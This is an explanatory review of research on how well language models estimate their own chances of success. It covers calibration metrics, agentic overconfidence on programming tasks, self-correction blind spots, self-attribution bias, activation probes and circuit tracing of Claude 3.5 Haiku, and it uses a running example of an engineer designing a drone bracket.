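*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) builds on P(IK), or "probability that I know", a measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Researchers have since mostly studied how good such predictions are and whether reasoning models make better ones.

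*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were overconfident, and that their calibration was worst on the problems they most often got wrong. A model that reports the same high confidence for nearly every answer will show this pattern. If it always reports 90%, its calibration error is 0.05 on a set where it gets 85% right and 0.50 on a set where it gets 40% right. A low calibration error on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when its reasoning is going badly.

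More recent results are somewhat better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, which was stronger for reasoning models. But confidence changed too little with task difficulty. Models can also be underconfident. In one condition, they reported 80.5% confidence when their actual chance of being right was 92.0%. Models without reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. This rounding creates ties, which limit how well confidence can rank answers.

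When the engineer asks also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a number given before the model starts can reflect only the problem, whereas one given afterwards can also reflect the reasoning and the answer. She can use the first to judge roughly how hard the brief is for this model, and the second to assess this particular bracket.

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information that its activations contain. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a simple classifier to estimate whether a reasoning model's answer was right, using the model's activations at the end of the answer. On factual questions, the classifier was well calibrated, while the model's stated confidence was too high. The researchers then replaced the confidence numbers in the model's responses with the classifier's scores and trained a model from the same family on the edited responses.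 For Qwen3-14B, this lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

Before that, a stated "90%" may have been closer to a decision to go ahead than to an estimate based on evidence. The paper cites a 2026 finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

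### Predicting success on longer tasks

Designing a bracket takes many steps, so tests on agents are more relevant to the engineer. Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, each of which could take about 15 minutes. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after reading the finished code change. This second agent could not run any code.

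| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Seeing the finished work didn't help them tell successes from failures and may have made them worse at it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, a setting whose exact name would be hard to know. The reviewing agent read a plausible solution that turned out to fail, and estimated an 82% chance of success.

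Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but possibly for different reasons. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions (11 and 12 points), so the instruction lowered its estimates without making it much better at telling the two apart. Rescaling GPT's original estimates reduced the ECE much further, to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad solutions and 8 for good ones, which suggests that it found some real faults, although the difference could be chance.

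Confidence usually fell during an attempt. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its confidence fell on attempts that would succeed as well as on those that would fail. An engineer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell below some level would have been almost as likely to stop a successful attempt as a failing one.

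Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend in confidence in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They asked the working model for a confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they went along. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also gave the model making the estimate a different role. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in another agent's unfinished work, which invites doubt. In both studies, more information about the work often failed to improve the predictions. Reasoning models also did no better than others in Barkan and colleagues' study, contrary to what they had expected.

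### When to stop or ask

A model that could estimate its chances well would know when to hand a problem back. If success brings some gain and failure some loss, going ahead is worthwhile on average only when:

confidence > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose the engineer saves one hour if a bracket holds and loses six if it breaks. The threshold is then 6/7, or about 86%. The model in the first example rates some answers at 90%, which is above the threshold. If 90% of those answers were right, she would save 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 hours on each, on average. But only 80% are right, so she loses an average of 0.4 hours on each, even though the model's ECE is only 0.05.

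Barkan and colleagues tested decisions of this kind by offering models nine programming contracts in a row, over 512 trials. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, and it learned the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

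By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet already had some ability to rank tasks by whether it could do them, and it began to profit from that ability only when it became choosier. The ability itself hadn't improved. Both models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they reported, so their main problem was that those probabilities were too high.

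### Finding errors in its own work

A model can also go wrong because it doesn't go back to check a mistake that it could recognize. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, he wrote a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, into the beginning of the model's own reply and let it continue. In the other, the same statement came from the user. He then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

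blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

The 14 open non-reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5%, which means they often corrected a mistake in the user's message but left the same mistake in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct themselves but usually didn't.

Tsui attributes this to training data. In the usual sets of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", whereas the reasoning used to train reasoning models contains many of them. After he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, its blind spot on one set of maths problems fell from 97% to 35%. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, meaning they did better with their own errors.

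The 64.5% comes from errors he planted, so it doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes. When he showed models mistakes they had really made, but presented them as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed many of the others because they didn't know the right answer.

A similar bias affects how models rate finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate its correctness from 0 to 10. When the code appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, the ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when models rated the code in the same reply they wrote it in, and to 0.92 when they rated it in the next reply, largely because they gave faulty code higher ratings. Giving models more room to reason didn't reliably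 remove the bias, so a model's habit of correcting itself while working may not carry over to judging the result.

In that study, simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another's. Those scores were for qualities such as originality, and the paper did not measure whether the models found errors.

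The engineer should therefore ask for the review in a new conversation, pasting in the design without saying who made it. But she shouldn't expect an AUROC of 0.99. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study also saw the work afresh, and they did little better than chance on a harder set of programming tasks.

A model's activations might reveal an error that isn't mentioned in its output. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) altered an earlier step in multi-step arithmetic problems and trained a classifier to detect the change from a model's activations. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for all five small models they tested, including one with reasoning switched on. But the same classifier was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't predict this either, because it clustered at two extreme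 values with about the same error rate.

The paper describes this as "knowing but not saying", which may credit the models with too much, since a classifier can detect a pattern that the model never uses. Telling a model to recheck whenever the classifier detected an error made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The researchers who traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 also used circuit tracing to study how it decides whether it can answer a question. They asked which sport Michael Batkin (an invented or obscure name) plays, and Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

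The trace shows that features leading Haiku to decline are active by default whenever a user asks it something. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. Haiku answers when asked about "Michael Jordan" because the name activates these suppressing features, and declines when asked about "Michael Batkin" because that name doesn't.

The interventions mostly supported this. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features much more than they normally vary, so they had probably found only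 part of the mechanism.

This arrangement works as long as Haiku has learned the relevant facts about every name it recognizes. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active. Haiku probably recognized his name, which suppressed the features for declining to answer, but couldn't recall any of his papers and made a reasonable guess from his field.

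When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features, the features for declining became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Haiku normally said that it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but it made one up when the researchers switched on the known-answer features.

Haiku's willingness to answer would do fairly well on a test of discrimination, because a model has usually learned more about people who appear often in its training data. It would fail when a name is familiar but the model never learned the fact in question. The same problem could arise with brackets. A model trained on a lot of text about drones may be confident about any brief that mentions one, even if the load is unusual.

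### Could an outsider have predicted it?

If confidence can come from a cue such as a familiar name, someone who sees only the question might predict the model's success as well as the model can. To check this, the engineer can collect the model's confidence on a few hundred briefs and test the brackets. The engineer can then give a second model of similar ability the results for some of the briefs and have it predict the first model's success on the rest.

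Suppose the first model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.75. If the second model scores 0.74 from the briefs alone, the first model's confidence may reflect little more than how hard each brief is. If the second model scores only 0.60 from the briefs but 0.75 when it also sees the drawings, the first model's confidence contains information about the particular design, but an outside observer can get that information from the drawing. The first model's confidence would suggest privileged access to how the work had gone only if its AUROC were higher than both of the second model's scores.

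*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) made the first of these comparisons. Given only the question, a Qwen and a Llama model were about equally good at predicting whether Qwen would get it right, and also whether Llama would. When they could also see the answer given, the stronger model predicted better, which the paper attributes to its greater knowledge of the right answers. The engineer's second model should therefore be of similar ability, because a much stronger one could predict better by solving the problem itself, even if the first model had some information about itself that the second lacked.

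Models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's difficulties can help predict another's failures. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore examined questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. It compared classifiers trained on a model's own activations with classifiers trained on another model's activations for the same question. In mathematical reasoning, the model's own activations gave no advantage even on these questions. Where one model's activations did give an advantage on the full set of questions, they were also unusually good for predicting other models' success, which suggests better representations in general rather than self-knowledge.

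### Right about the answer, wrong about the steps

Even if the bracket model passes all these comparisons, its account of how it designed the bracket may be wrong. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score depend only on the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right. None of the scores would change if the engineer replaced every account the model gave with a story about bird bones.

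Haiku's addition shows how a model could judge its accuracy well while misdescribing its method. It could be 99% confident in its sums, get 99 in 100 right, and still claim to have carried the 1 when it had combined the sum's rough size with its final digit. To set its confidence correctly, it only needs a good estimate of how often it gets such sums right, which it can have without knowing its method. A model could also report every step correctly and be far too confident in the result.

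Singh and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on people, who may judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it feels instead of by inspecting the memory. Confidence can track accuracy without a separate process that monitors the reasoning, because it draws on the same evidence as the answer.

The engineer could ask the model for a separate confidence in each step, such as the load path, the wall thickness and the lattice. In some copies of the session, she would put an error into one step. If confidence fell only for that step, the model would be tracking where its written work was weak. She would also need to show the same text to a second model, because that model might find the faulty step just as easily.
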